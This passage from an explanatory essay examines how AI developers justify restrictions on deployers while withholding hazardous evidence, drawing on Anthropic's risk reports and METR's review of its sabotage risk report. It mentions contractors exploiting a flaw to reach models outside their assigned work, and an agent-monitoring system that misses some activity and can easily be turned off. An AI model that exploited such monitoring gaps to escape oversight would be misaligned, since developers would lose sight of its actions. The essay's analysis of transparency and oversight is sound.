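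Briefings can also leak, and vetting the recipients may not prevent it. The contractors whose accounts had no biology filter had all passed some form of vetting, but Anthropic found that many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even an attacker with basic training. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A company that briefs hundreds of customers should expect at least one to be careless.

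Under the model, briefings appear worthwhile only for some deployers. Suppose the developer in the example names the hazard publicly and then gives 100 of its 1,000 deployers the full evidence. If their compliance rises from 78% to 80%, the extra benefit is only $100,000, and a leak that added 0.01 percentage points to the chance of misuse would cancel it out. Briefings make more sense for the few deployers whose mistakes could do unusual harm, such as those using an AI model without its normal safeguards.

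### Confirmation from outside

If the developer cannot show deployers its evidence, it can show someone the deployers trust. Britain's cybersecurity agency played a similar role in December 2026, when it confirmed that a secret discovery about encryption was real.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the public version of Anthropic's report with the full one. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal and that, on balance, Anthropic's published reasons justified the removals. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about how its models differed in capability. The final report described the kind of estimate Anthropic had shared with METR but left out the estimate. The public learned that the evidence existed and that an outsider had found it relevant.

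The reviewer depends on what the developer chooses to share. In its 2026 review, METR notes that Anthropic gave it further information privately, and that METR did not assess whether all of this belonged in the report. A reviewer may also hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs. To limit this problem, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with companies like it.

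Outside review is also slow and uncommon. Anthropic gives reviewers about 30 days to comment. It commits to a full review only when a model has greatly accelerated AI research and the report on it omits too much for an outside reader to judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at other times, but had not done so when Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report.

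Anthropic had a Claude model check that report against internal documents, and published the output. One criticism was that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It deserves credit for publishing them, but a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, and readers still don't know what happened in the incident.

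No reviewer seems to have checked the reasons for a particular restriction on deployers. A reviewer who did would not need to publish much. The laboratory-assistant company might be satisfied if an independent biologist wrote, "I have seen the tests, they support a block on virology, and the details would help an attacker." The company would still have to take the biologist's word about how broad the block should be.

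### Delayed publication

Some reasons are dangerous to state only for a while. Anthropic published its account of the missing contractor filters on 14 August 2026, about four months after closing the gap. By then, nobody could use that gap, and the company hoped other developers would check for similar ones. The account could still give an attacker the idea of looking for the same weakness elsewhere, and Anthropic thought the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps existed.

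Delaying disclosure works less well for details about the model's abilities. A repair can't remove those abilities, so the developer may not be able to say when the details will be safe to publish. Lewis and colleagues add that some information becomes more hazardous with time, for instance if a technique it depends on gets much cheaper.

Deployers have to make decisions while they wait for an explanation. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it said it would discuss the remaining danger from new biological weapons in more detail in a later risk report, which came out about nine weeks after the release. A company that designed a product in June might have made different choices if it had read the fuller account. A developer that delays an explanation should give a date or name the event it is waiting for, because otherwise the delay can easily become permanent.

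### Saying openly that a reason is missing

A developer that cannot explain a restriction can still say that it is withholding something. Anthropic's policy commits it to disclose each removal from the public version of a risk report and to try to justify it briefly. In the August 2026 report, the company acknowledged that its system for monitoring AI agents did not cover all of their activity and could easily be turned off. It gave the details only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on ai.rud.is, considers this reasonable, but still "a notable extra gap in transparency".

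A developer could tell a deployer something similar: "We block these questions for safety reasons. We have further evidence that we are not publishing because it could help an attacker." The laboratory-assistant company would then know that it had only part of the explanation. Bostrom also argues against offering a pretext instead, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and people may damage them by making convenient exceptions. A developer that lies once, even for a good reason, makes its other safety explanations harder to believe.

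Admitting that information has been withheld can still attract attackers and start rumours, as the December 2026 warnings about encryption did. Anthropic said publicly that its monitoring had simple weaknesses, which could encourage someone to look for them. A developer can reduce this risk by not hinting at how easy the withheld information would be to exploit.

The main weakness is that a developer with no secret evidence can still claim to have some. Deployers may believe the claim more readily if the developer has a record of publishing facts that make it look bad. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic this kind of credit for the August report, which revealed alarming mistakes that the company did not have to disclose. But his favourable verdict holds only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot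 check.
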